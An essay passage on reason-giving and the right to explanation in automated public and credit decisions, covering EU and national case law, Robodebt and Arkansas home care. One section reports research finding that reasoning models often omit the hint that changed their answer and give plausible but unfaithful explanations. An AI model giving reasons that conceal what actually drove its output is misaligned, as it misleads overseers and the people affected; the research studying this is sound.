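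The argument has some force. A person who gives a reason treats a fact as supporting a conclusion, and others can hold them to it. If the sister's presence justifies cutting eleven hours from this household's allowance, it should justify the same cut for another household in the same position. A language model, however, produces text that fits the text it receives. It will write three good paragraphs defending a cut to 17 hours if asked, and probably three more defending leaving the allowance at 28. Those paragraphs don't commit anyone to anything, so it seems odd to call them anyone's reasons.

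Much of what the law requires of reasons is unaffected by this argument. A tribunal can check whether the sister is available and whether the rule deducts eleven hours without knowing who wrote the reasons. So a machine can state justifying reasons, and the department can adopt them as its own and answer for them, as it does when a junior clerk writes the draft. But the argument does cast doubt on whether the machine's text contains the motivating reasons, that is, whether the considerations in the draft had anything to do with the recommendation. The claim that the machine "only predicts words" doesn't settle that, because it describes the output, while the dispute is about what happens inside the system before the output.

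Another of Pasquale's arguments would hold even if the drafts were excellent. He takes it from *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a planned bridge and land that Aboriginal women held sacred. A statute required the minister to consider public submissions, and he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to consider the contents of the submissions himself, and that a summary gave him only somebody else's view of them. A referee who signs after reading the machine's account of a hearing seems to be in the same position.

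This is a good argument against the Nevada plan, but it isn't about machines, since people wrote the summary that failed in *Tickner*. The duty also came from the word "consider" in one statute, much as the mental element in Pintarich's tax case came from one reading of the word "decision". Pasquale recognises that the duty has practical limits. Another Australian case involved more than 700 pages of submissions, and he doesn't think the minister had to read every page. But the minister, or the referee, must personally consider the arguments that might decide the case.

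### The administrative Turing test

Olsen and colleagues argue that a machine's reasons should meet the same standard as an official's. In their example, a Danish parent asks for compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child, and the authority refuses because the illness is not "serious" in the statutory sense. The parent needs to know the legal basis, the important facts and how the authority connected them. A diagram of the software would help no more than a scan of the caseworker's brain. The law accepts officials' reasons even though nobody can inspect their brains, so they argue that it should accept reasons of the same quality from a system that nobody can inspect.

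Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test" to keep the quality up. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine shows an ability to think if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. In the administrative version, an authority sends perhaps 10 per cent of its cases to both a caseworker and an algorithm, and each writes a draft decision. A second official receives the two drafts in a uniform format, without knowing which is which, and finalises the more convincing one. The result goes back into the algorithm's training data. They also describe a simpler scheme in which the algorithm drafts about 80 per cent of cases and people draft the rest from scratch. The human drafts are meant to stop the algorithm from learning only from its own output, and to let practice change as society does.

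This is a design for decision support, in which an official signs every decision, and it comes with no trial results. It is attractive because it compares the machine with real officials instead of ideal ones. Danish officials do not always explain their decisions well. The country's ombudsman criticised an authority that refused a disabled couple fertility treatment without saying why, and a municipality that stopped a sick man's payments, citing a new medical statement without saying what in it had changed.

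The test's weakness is that it rewards the more convincing draft. Language models are best at writing convincing prose, and a reader comparing two drafts cannot tell whether either reports the considerations that produced its result. Drafts could pass the test every time and still break the Danish rule that reasons must be truthful. Galetta and Hofmann have the same worry about software that takes another system's output and reconstructs a possible reason for it. The reconstruction may contain considerations that the software has learned to treat as legitimate, while the "real" ones were different.

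### Do models report their real reasons?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by changing something that ought not to matter and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports such a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for the hinted answer.

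In a benefits office, the hint could be a caseworker's remark that the claimant seemed difficult. If that remark changed the recommendation, a draft that cited only the evidence would give a false account of why the recommendation was made, even if the draft was well reasoned.

An experiment without planted hints gave much lower figures. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues separately asked models questions such as "is X larger than Y?" and "is Y larger than X?" Some models systematically contradicted themselves by answering yes to both, with plausible arguments each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

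Claude 3.7 Sonnet thus did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other, but the tests measure different things. The hints were a strong and slightly embarrassing influence that the model could leave out of its reasoning, while the reversed questions only catch a bias strong enough to produce a contradiction. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the figures don't predict how today's systems would behave. They still show that fluent, relevant reasoning can omit the factor that decided the answer, and an agency that buys a drafting system would have to test for such omissions.

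### Do people?

The classic evidence on people is about as discouraging. Nisbett and Wilson, two psychologists, reviewed it in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Asked for their reasons, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what influenced their choices and instead offer what would normally be a sensible reason for them. Pasquale's complaint about machines, that they produce something that resembles their reasons, therefore often applies to people too.

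In an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal from a realistic file. They varied which way an earlier precedent pointed and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. The precedent had no detectable effect on the outcome, while the defendant's character had a large one. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. The sample was small, but the result suggests that legal training and a duty to write reasons do not ensure that human judges disclose what influenced their decisions.

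The claim that only human beings can give reasons looks weak if giving reasons means accurately reporting what moved the decision-maker, because neither people nor language models do that reliably. Hidden bias is a more serious problem in a machine, though, because a judge's hidden sympathy affects only that judge's cases, while an unstated bias in a drafting system could affect every unemployment appeal in Nevada.

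### A state that can be inspected

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could turn out to be better than people on this point. He wants a "scrutable" state, one that courts, legislators and the public can understand well enough to oversee. When an examiner refuses a disability claim, nobody can verify that the stated reasons match the thinking that led to the refusal, and even the examiner may not know whether they do. Administrative law relies on paperwork, so it holds officials to account for what they say they did. An AI system is also opaque, but researchers can examine its internals, change parts of them and record what happens.

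Some evidence suggests that this can work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model estimated the size of the sum along one path, computed the last digit along another, and combined the results. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it produced an explanation of the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation was unfaithful, like the shoppers', but here the researchers could see the real process and detect the discrepancy. Adding two-digit numbers is much simpler than deciding a disability claim, however, and Caputo accepts that current techniques give only limited insight into large models.

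For now, he would rely less on reasons. If courts insist that agencies explain AI-assisted decisions in the traditional way, he expects agencies to offer good stories written after the fact. He would have judges ask whether the agency documented, tested and monitored the system, and whether independent auditors checked it. If so, he thinks judges should presume that the system's technical side is reasonable unless a challenger can point to a specific flaw.

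Such an audit would guard against arbitrary government, perhaps better than a hundred thousand individual letters, but it would do much less for the duty's other purposes. The woman who lost eleven hours of care cannot base an appeal on a finding that the system performs well overall, and that finding doesn't show her that anyone dealt with her case. Caputo seems aware of this, since he also wants claimants to receive individual explanations that cite evidence in the file, and agencies to test those explanations against how the system behaves in similar cases.

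For the software behind the care allowance, such a test would be easy. Its rules are explicit, so the sentence about the sister could come straight from the step that deducted the hours. Somebody would still have to check that the code matches the law, because Citron (2008) warned in *Technological Due Process* that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code. The letter might cite the regulation while the program applied a slightly different rule. Nobody can rerun an official's decision with one fact changed, but the agency can rerun the program with the sister living elsewhere and see whether the 28 hours come back. If they don't, something other than the sister's presence also reduced the hours, and the letter left it out.

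## The right to have an automated decision explained

Only the agency can rerun the program to see what it would decide if the sister lived elsewhere, so the woman who lost eleven hours of care has to ask the agency what happened. In the European Union, data-protection law entitles her to an *explanation*, meaning an account of how the decision was made, including which data affected it and how. The sentence about an available adult relative was a reason, but an explanation would add that the software picked up the sister from the change-of-address form, that it treats any adult relative at the address as available, and that this alone caused the eleven-hour cut.

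### What the GDPR promised

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to find out from the "controller", the company or authority that decides why and how to process their data, whether it makes automated decisions about them. At least where Article 22 covers those decisions, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked.

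None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals are introductory statements that help courts interpret the regulation but create no duties by themselves. The binding list in Article 22(3) includes human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation.

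*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* reports some legal controversy over whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman said in 2016 that it would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it would not, because the legislators had put the explanation in a recital rather than an article, and because a company could describe the "logic involved" in general terms before making any decisions. Selbst and Powles argued that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights, and that nobody can contest a decision without knowing how it was made. Under Wachter and her colleagues' reading, a borrower who was refused a loan could expect general information about credit scoring, while Selbst and Powles's reading would entitle her to an explanation of her own refusal.

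### Ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her automatically, and the rating suggested that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already told her, which was little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, and the ruling became final. CK received nothing more, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the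 company had done enough.

She challenged the city's decision, so Vienna's administrative court had to work out what the company owed her in practice. It appointed an expert, who thought she should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

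The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. The Vienna judges had good reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed with Selbst and Powles. It compared translations of "meaningful", which variously stress usefulness, importance and intelligibility, and held that these senses complement each other. It relied mainly on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), reasoning that people cannot properly exercise their rights to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it unless they understand what led to it. It concluded that the article gives them a "genuine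 right to an explanation", which covers how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

The controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data were used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, adds that she should understand how they were used. The controller must explain this even if the system is complex. The words "actually applied" also make a faithful explanation a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet had to account for any difference between the real assessment and the flattering one it had sent to CK.

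The Court held that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

The Court was less helpful on how CK could know that the explanation was true. She is entitled to her own data, including her credit profile, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list or require the company to give her other people's scores. If she suspects that the explanation is false, she will probably have to go back to the authority or a court.

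Trade secrets can limit what an applicant receives, but the company does not decide by how much. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the material to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected that rule because a member state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance. Its judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour.

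### When an official signs

If a clerk employed by the operator had considered CK's score and her payment history with the company before refusing her, the decision would not have been solely automated, so she might have had no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so the right also covers decisions that people make with AI support. These systems are the ones listed in Annex III to the Act, except those for critical infrastructure, and include systems for credit scoring, recruitment and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has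 legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, which leaves cases like CK's to the GDPR.

The wording may require little of organisations. An explanation such as "The system ranked your application as high-risk, and our officer followed the ranking" describes the system's role accurately, but it doesn't tell the applicant why she received that ranking, which is presumably what she wanted to know.

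The Act originally made the right applicable from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the legislators set fixed dates for obligations that the Commission had wanted to link to the availability of technical standards. The amendment delayed the main duties for high-risk systems but did not change Article 86, which is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, so the August 2026 date appears to stand. An organisation might still argue that nobody can rely on the right until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk also apply.

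Article 86 would probably not help the woman with the care allowance anyway, because software that only follows rules written entirely by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. She would have to rely on the GDPR, which covers automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI.

### A loan refused by two points

An invented credit score shows how much the form of an explanation matters. A lender awards points for four things and automatically refuses anyone with fewer than 38. The applicant below scores 36. The last two columns compare her with a typical successful applicant, who earns €2,500 a month, has lived at one address for four years, has a permanent job and has missed no payments.

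| Factor | Rule | Applicant | Her points | Typical success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net monthly income | 1 point per full €100, up to 30 | €1,900 | 19 | 25 | −6 |
| Time at address | 2 points per full year, up to 10 | 1 year | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Employment | permanent 15, fixed-term 5, none 0 | fixed-term | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Missed payments in three years | 20, less 10 for each, minimum 0 | one | 10 | 20 | −10 |
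| **Total** | **38 needed** | | **36** | **68** | **−32** |

The lender could write, "With €200 more income you would have passed." This is called a counterfactual, because it describes what would have happened if one fact had been different. It is true because €2,100 would give her 21 points for income and 38 in total. She learns from it how close she came and what she might aim for, and it is the sort of explanation the Luxembourg judges had in mind.

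But suppose she paid the bill on time and the record of a missed payment is wrong. Correcting it would raise her score to 46, well above the threshold, but an explanation about income gives her no reason to check. The lender could also have told her, truthfully, that a second full year at her address would be enough. Whoever chooses which counterfactual to print therefore affects whether she looks for extra work, waits a year or looks for an old bank statement.

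A list of feature contributions, meaning the amount each factor added to or took from the score, would help her more here. Compared with the typical successful applicant, she lost ten points each for her missed payment and her fixed-term job, so she would probably look at the payment record. But the ranking depends on the comparison. When contributions are measured from zero, income adds the most, at 19 points, and the missed payment no longer appears as a loss because her payment record still adds ten. Both lists describe the same score correctly, but she cannot work out how close she came unless the lender also gives her the pass mark.

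With the complete table, she can check every entry and the addition. It has only four factors and is easy to read, so the Court's objection to complex formulas hardly applies. The objection would carry more weight against a scoring model with hundreds of interacting factors. The table also includes the intervals that the Vienna expert wanted, so she can see that earning €1,999 would still have given her only 19 points. She cannot tell from the table alone whether the lender used it. If she learned that someone with identical details had scored 46, she would know something was wrong, which is why the expert also asked for other people's scores.

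She might accept all the figures and still object to a rule that counts moving house against her. Perhaps she moved to look after a parent or to get away from a violent partner. The lender may have evidence that recent movers repay less often, or it may have copied the factor from an old scorecard. Even good evidence would not settle whether it is fair to treat her as a worse risk because other people who moved did not repay. The table, the contributions and the counterfactual do not address this. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires companies to describe the principles they applied, but a company can describe a principle accurately without defending it.

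### Secrecy, self-learning systems and fundamental rights

CK relied on a regulation, which the EU legislature could amend. Other courts have connected opacity with constitutional and human rights. Their rulings can be used to test the claim about human decision-makers by asking whether the defect was that no human took part or that nobody could understand what the system did.

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council examined a bill that allowed authorities to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. The senators who challenged it argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation. The Council disagreed, reasoning that an authority still makes an individual assessment when an algorithm applies rules and criteria that the authority has set beforehand.

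The senators had more success arguing that an authority using self-learning algorithms, which can revise the rules they apply, would no longer know the basis for its own decisions. The Council upheld the provision on algorithmic decisions but read a limit into it. The authority must control the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how the system handled their case. It therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's supervision and approval. The Council requires people to control changes to the rules, and officials who hear an appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. However, it does not require anyone to look at each case before the decision takes effect.

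The French position on secrecy is stricter than the one in CK's case. If an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision, so secrecy is never weighed against the right to an explanation. The law also excludes sensitive data, including health data, from such decisions, so a French agency probably could not have automated the cut to a disabled woman's care.

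Dutch judges considered a system that did involve people. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked government records to find possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, housing and tax records. A risk model gave points for suspicious combinations, and anyone above a threshold became a potential hit. Analysts at a government inspectorate checked these hits for errors before the minister issued a "risk report", which marked someone as worth investigating. The authorities did not have to tell people they were the subject of a report, and could not use it as the sole basis for a penalty.

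The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found a violation of Article 8, on private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a sufficiently pressing purpose, but objected that the state kept the model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, while the campaigners who had sued called it deep learning. The state had refused to disclose the model in case people adjusted their behaviour, so the judges could not verify the state's description. They did not see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report produced this way. They were also concerned about bias, since the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts" and nobody outside could check whether it linked poverty or an immigrant background with fraud.

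The campaigners also argued that the reports were automated decisions without meaningful human intervention, which the GDPR prohibits. The Hague District Court left that question open, but it found the analysts' check for false positives insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret. Of the three rulings, this is the clearest example of human involvement failing to cure the defect. The judges also criticised the quantity of data and the lack of independent review beforehand, so transparency alone might not have saved SyRI. They suggested that further legal safeguards might have compensated for the secrecy.

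The lack of human involvement and the lack of an explanation are harder to separate in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerned a directive under which authorities automatically screen air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. One method compares the data with "pre-determined" criteria. According to passages quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court held that this term rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It added that such technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter.

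In this case the Court objected to both. But the human supervision it required was of changes to the criteria, and its argument about the right to a remedy depended on whether the program could be understood. The directive separately requires officials to review each match individually. If no one can find out why the program picked out a passenger, the reviewing official has little to review, and adding another official would not help.

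### What people need an explanation for

The rulings give little guidance on how much a person must understand. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what people need to do with an explanation. One of her examples is a scoring model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The city dismissed some teachers partly because of their scores, and they could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

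Vredenburgh, a philosopher, thinks that such people lack "informed self-advocacy", the ability to argue for one's interests when an institution makes its rules, to plan one's conduct to meet those rules, and to hold decision-makers to account when they make mistakes or act unfairly. People can do without this in a club they are free to leave, but they need it where they cannot reasonably avoid an institution and those in charge have more power and know more about the rules. Without it, she argues, the institution's power over them is neither fair nor legitimate. She counts a protection as a right if it guards an important interest better than the alternatives do and without too great a burden, and she argues that explanations meet this test.

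Vredenburgh also wants decision-makers to provide what the loan applicant was missing, a statement of the rule and the main reasons for having it. She calls this a normative explanation. Her example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get a series of low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that someone without a lawyer for a father would probably have done nothing with the same evidence. People need to know why an employer thinks a test is relevant to the job in order to contest its use.

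For planning, people need causal explanations, which Vredenburgh understands as general information about what tends to produce the outcome the rules are designed to find. Unlike the sentence about €200, which concerns a single decision, this information is useful over a lifetime. Knowing which habits help people repay loans is more useful than knowing how to gain two points from one lender. Causal explanations also partly answer the Dutch government's fear that people would adjust their behaviour, since a state has little reason to object if they adjust it by complying with the law. The worry is more serious where people can change an indicator without changing the conduct behind it, but she thinks causal explanations make such gaming less attractive.

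One obvious objection is that detailed personal explanations would be expensive to produce, while cheap general ones might be useless. In response, Vredenburgh proposes general descriptions of the rules, together with free advisers who help people apply them. She cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and so produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could recognise the error in their own notices without a detailed personal explanation. By contrast, when Indiana automated welfare eligibility, claimants whose notices gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

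CK's case shows a weakness in this proposal. "Equal weighting" described a rule in general terms but did not account for the result. Someone has to check that the general description matches what the system did in the individual case. Vredenburgh recognises that a simplified account can create an illusion of understanding, and she relies partly on advisers who see many cases and can spot patterns. An adviser with fifty files like CK's might have noticed the discrepancy, but CK could not have if she had only the general description.

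None of this requires a human to make the decision. Vredenburgh even allows that the free adviser might be an AI system where the institution distributes benefits and no single decision matters much. She wants human advisers where people face serious harm or must navigate an appeal. Where the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, she would prohibit a procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. The care allowance is an entitlement, so she would presumably apply the stricter standard to it.

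### Do machines face a higher standard?

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation only when a decision is automated. If a shop assistant had refused CK because he disliked her accent, it would not have entitled her to an explanation. Critics see a double standard, since people can be as opaque as software and have long explained themselves badly. If regulators prohibit an accurate system because nobody can fully explain it, the work may also go back to officials who are less accurate and no easier to understand.

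*Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a "symmetry thesis" that there is no special moral reason to demand explanations from machines. On this view, people have a general right to an explanation when others make choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand, and automated decisions are one instance. Vredenburgh's argument also covers both human and automated decisions. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which human authorities arrest and execute a man without ever telling him the charge.

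The objection is therefore a problem for the GDPR but does little to weaken her argument. It also gives no reason to abolish the right for automated decisions, because someone denied a loan on a shop assistant's whim needs an explanation as much as CK did. Requiring more of human decision-makers could also remove the inconsistency. *No right to an explanation* instead denies that such a right exists in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. Anyone who accepts that conclusion must find another justification for the duties to explain that many legal systems already impose on officials.

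Vredenburgh would hold algorithms to a standard at least as strict as the one for people, and perhaps a stricter one, because explaining them can be less burdensome. That seems right for the four-line credit score and the care allowance software. It is much less obvious for large models, whose developers often cannot say which considerations produced an output. An official's decision might even be easier to explain, because people can at least ask the official a follow-up question, though the answer may be no more faithful than the model's.

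In the care allowance case, the agency could easily give an informative explanation. It could show the woman that its rule treats every adult relative at her address as available, and tell her why it adopted that rule. She would then know what to dispute. But her sister might work nights or have a bad back, and a program with no field for either could still deduct the eleven hours, even if the agency explained the decision perfectly.

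## Taking account of hardship in the individual case

A program that ignores the sister's night shifts or bad back is legally defective only if the law entitles the woman with the care allowance to *individual assessment*, which means considering her particular circumstances rather than applying a rule or an average. Human rights law grants this entitlement only in some situations.

### Where a person's suffering counts in law

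Article 3 of the European Convention and Article 7 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibit inhuman or degrading treatment. Article 3 applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court held that whether treatment reaches that level depends on all the circumstances, including how long it lasted, how it affected the person and sometimes the person's sex, age and health. *Price v. the United Kingdom* (2001) concerned Adele Price, who was born with severely shortened limbs, had kidney trouble and was jailed in England for contempt of court. She spent the first night in a cold police cell, where she had to sleep in her wheelchair because she could not use the bed. Most prisoners would only have been uncomfortable there. The Court found that her treatment was degrading, although nobody had meant to humiliate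 her.

Few benefit cuts come near that threshold. They are more likely to raise an issue of *proportionality*, which requires an interference with a right to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. *McDonald v. the United Kingdom* (2014) resembles the care allowance case. Elaine McDonald, who had had a stroke, needed help to reach a commode at night. Her London council wanted to save money by giving her incontinence pads instead of a night carer. The Court treated this as an interference with her private life under Article 8. It awarded her €1,000 for a period of almost a year in which the council had acted against its own assessment of her needs. She lost on the later period because the council had reassessed her and the British authorities had weighed her interests against those of other people who relied on the same budget. Article 8 therefore required the authorities to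 weigh her situation, but not to provide the carer.

Compensation for distress also depends on what a particular person went through. The European Court can award it under Article 41 of the Convention, and Article 82 of the GDPR covers "non-material damage". But in long runs of similar complaints, such as those about slow trials, the Court sets awards using scales rather than looking closely at each person's suffering.

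Proportionality does not always require individual assessment either. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), which concerned a ban on political advertising on television, the Court accepted that a state may define certain situations in advance and apply a general rule to them regardless of the individual facts, even if this produces some hard cases. The Court examines how carefully the legislature and the national courts considered the need for such a rule. The state does not have to prove that a less strict rule would have failed, provided the legislature stayed within the discretion the Convention allows it. Pension ages and income limits are rules of this kind, and officials have long applied them without asking who would suffer. There is therefore no general right to individual assessment, though the case for it becomes stronger as more is at stake and is strongest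 when the state proposes to kill somebody.

### The mandatory death penalty

In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down death penalty laws that left juries free to choose who should die. North Carolina responded by making death automatic for first-degree murder. James Woodson had been drinking and stayed in the car while two other men went into a shop, where one of them killed the cashier. He said the killer had forced him to come by hitting him and threatening his life. Two of the four men involved pleaded guilty to lesser charges and avoided the death penalty, but nothing about Woodson's part in the crime could affect his sentence. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Court held by five votes to four that the law was unconstitutional. The leading opinion objected that it treated convicted people as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". It said that respect for humanity requires a court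 to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence before imposing a death sentence.

The UN Human Rights Committee reached a similar result in *Thompson v. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines* (2000), which concerned a man sentenced to death for murdering a small girl. It held that a death sentence based only on the category of the crime deprives the person of life arbitrarily, contrary to Article 6 of the Covenant. The government pointed out that Thompson could ask for a pardon, but the Committee did not accept that executive mercy could replace a court's consideration of his case. Several members dissented, partly because the Covenant does not expressly require courts to have a choice of sentence.

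*Reyes v. The Queen* (2002) was an appeal from Belize to the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Patrick Reyes had shot a man and his wife after a dispute over a fence. In Belize, the death sentence was automatic for murder by shooting, while for a less serious class of murders the judge could impose life imprisonment if there were special extenuating circumstances. Lord Bingham wrote that a defendant must have a chance to persuade the court that death would be disproportionate in his case, and that to deny him this is to treat him "as no human being should be treated". The Privy Council also held that the possibility of a pardon was no substitute for that chance.

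Human judges passed all three sentences. They had heard the evidence and were presumably capable of pity, but after a guilty verdict they had nothing left to decide. These cases are a problem for the view that a human decision-maker is enough to satisfy the law, because at sentencing the judge carried out a rule much as a program would. The objection was that nobody with power over the sentence could weigh the case. It would apply equally to software that executed the same rule, even if an official with no power to depart from the rule were added.

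The Belize statute also shows that a rule can produce the wrong result even when every fact is correct. Its drafters wanted to identify the worst murders and chose a feature that a court could easily establish, the use of a gun. A man who fired in a panic was certain to be sentenced to death, while one who had planned a stabbing for weeks might be able to ask the court to spare his life. The criterion "adult relative at the address" is likewise easy to check but only loosely connected with whether anyone can lift the woman out of the bath. France's Constitutional Council accepted that an authority makes an individual assessment when an algorithm applies criteria set beforehand. By that standard, the court in Belize assessed Reyes individually, because it established that he had used a gun.

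The death penalty cases have limits as precedents. The courts did not consider whether anything other than a human court could do the weighing, since nobody had proposed it. Courts have also been slow to extend the principle to lesser penalties. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to apply it to a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing cocaine, so the principle will not directly help someone who has lost eleven hours of care a week. The cases do show that where the law requires individual assessment, a human who can only apply the rule does not meet that requirement.

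### Home care in Arkansas

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment about home care with an algorithm. Until 2016, a nurse interviewed each physically disabled Medicaid recipient, filled in a survey of 286 questions and set the weekly hours of care, up to a maximum of 56. The state expected the algorithm to be cheaper and less prone to favouritism. It sorted people into categories, which a vendor's software converted into hours. People could not move to another category even if their needs changed.

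Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued on behalf of recipients whose hours had fallen by an average of 43 per cent, equivalent to a cut from 56 hours a week to about 32. De Liban estimated that the change had hurt 47 per cent of recipients. These figures don't show how many of the decisions were wrong, since some nurses may have been too generous. But some results were absurd. The algorithm counted a person with an amputated foot as having no foot problems. It gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone. Severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet.

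De Liban found these faults by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. The agency had not made this comparison, and its officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. At the trial, De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had designed the algorithm, to check one plaintiff's result by hand, and Fries found that the system had made a mistake.

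A federal judge prohibited the agency from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them. The agency kept using the system, and in 2018 a state judge ordered it to stop because it had not told the public during rulemaking that software would replace human decision-makers. These grounds would still have allowed a state to use an algorithm if it explained the algorithm and consulted the public properly. Neither judge had to decide whether disabled people are entitled to a nurse's judgment. A nurse would have noticed the missing foot, but the agency had removed the nurses' power to act on it.

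### Debts from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on a much simpler calculation. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. If the annual figure did not match what the person had reported, the software could divide it by 26 and treat the result as their income for every fortnight.

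Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns A$26,000 and does not claim the benefit. She then loses her job and claims it for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she has no income.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
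| Income above A$200 | A$0 | A$800 |
| Reduction at 50 per cent | A$0 | A$400 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,200** |

The software did this arithmetic correctly, but she owes nothing. Averaging works only for people who earn about the same all year, and many people claim benefits because their earnings vary.

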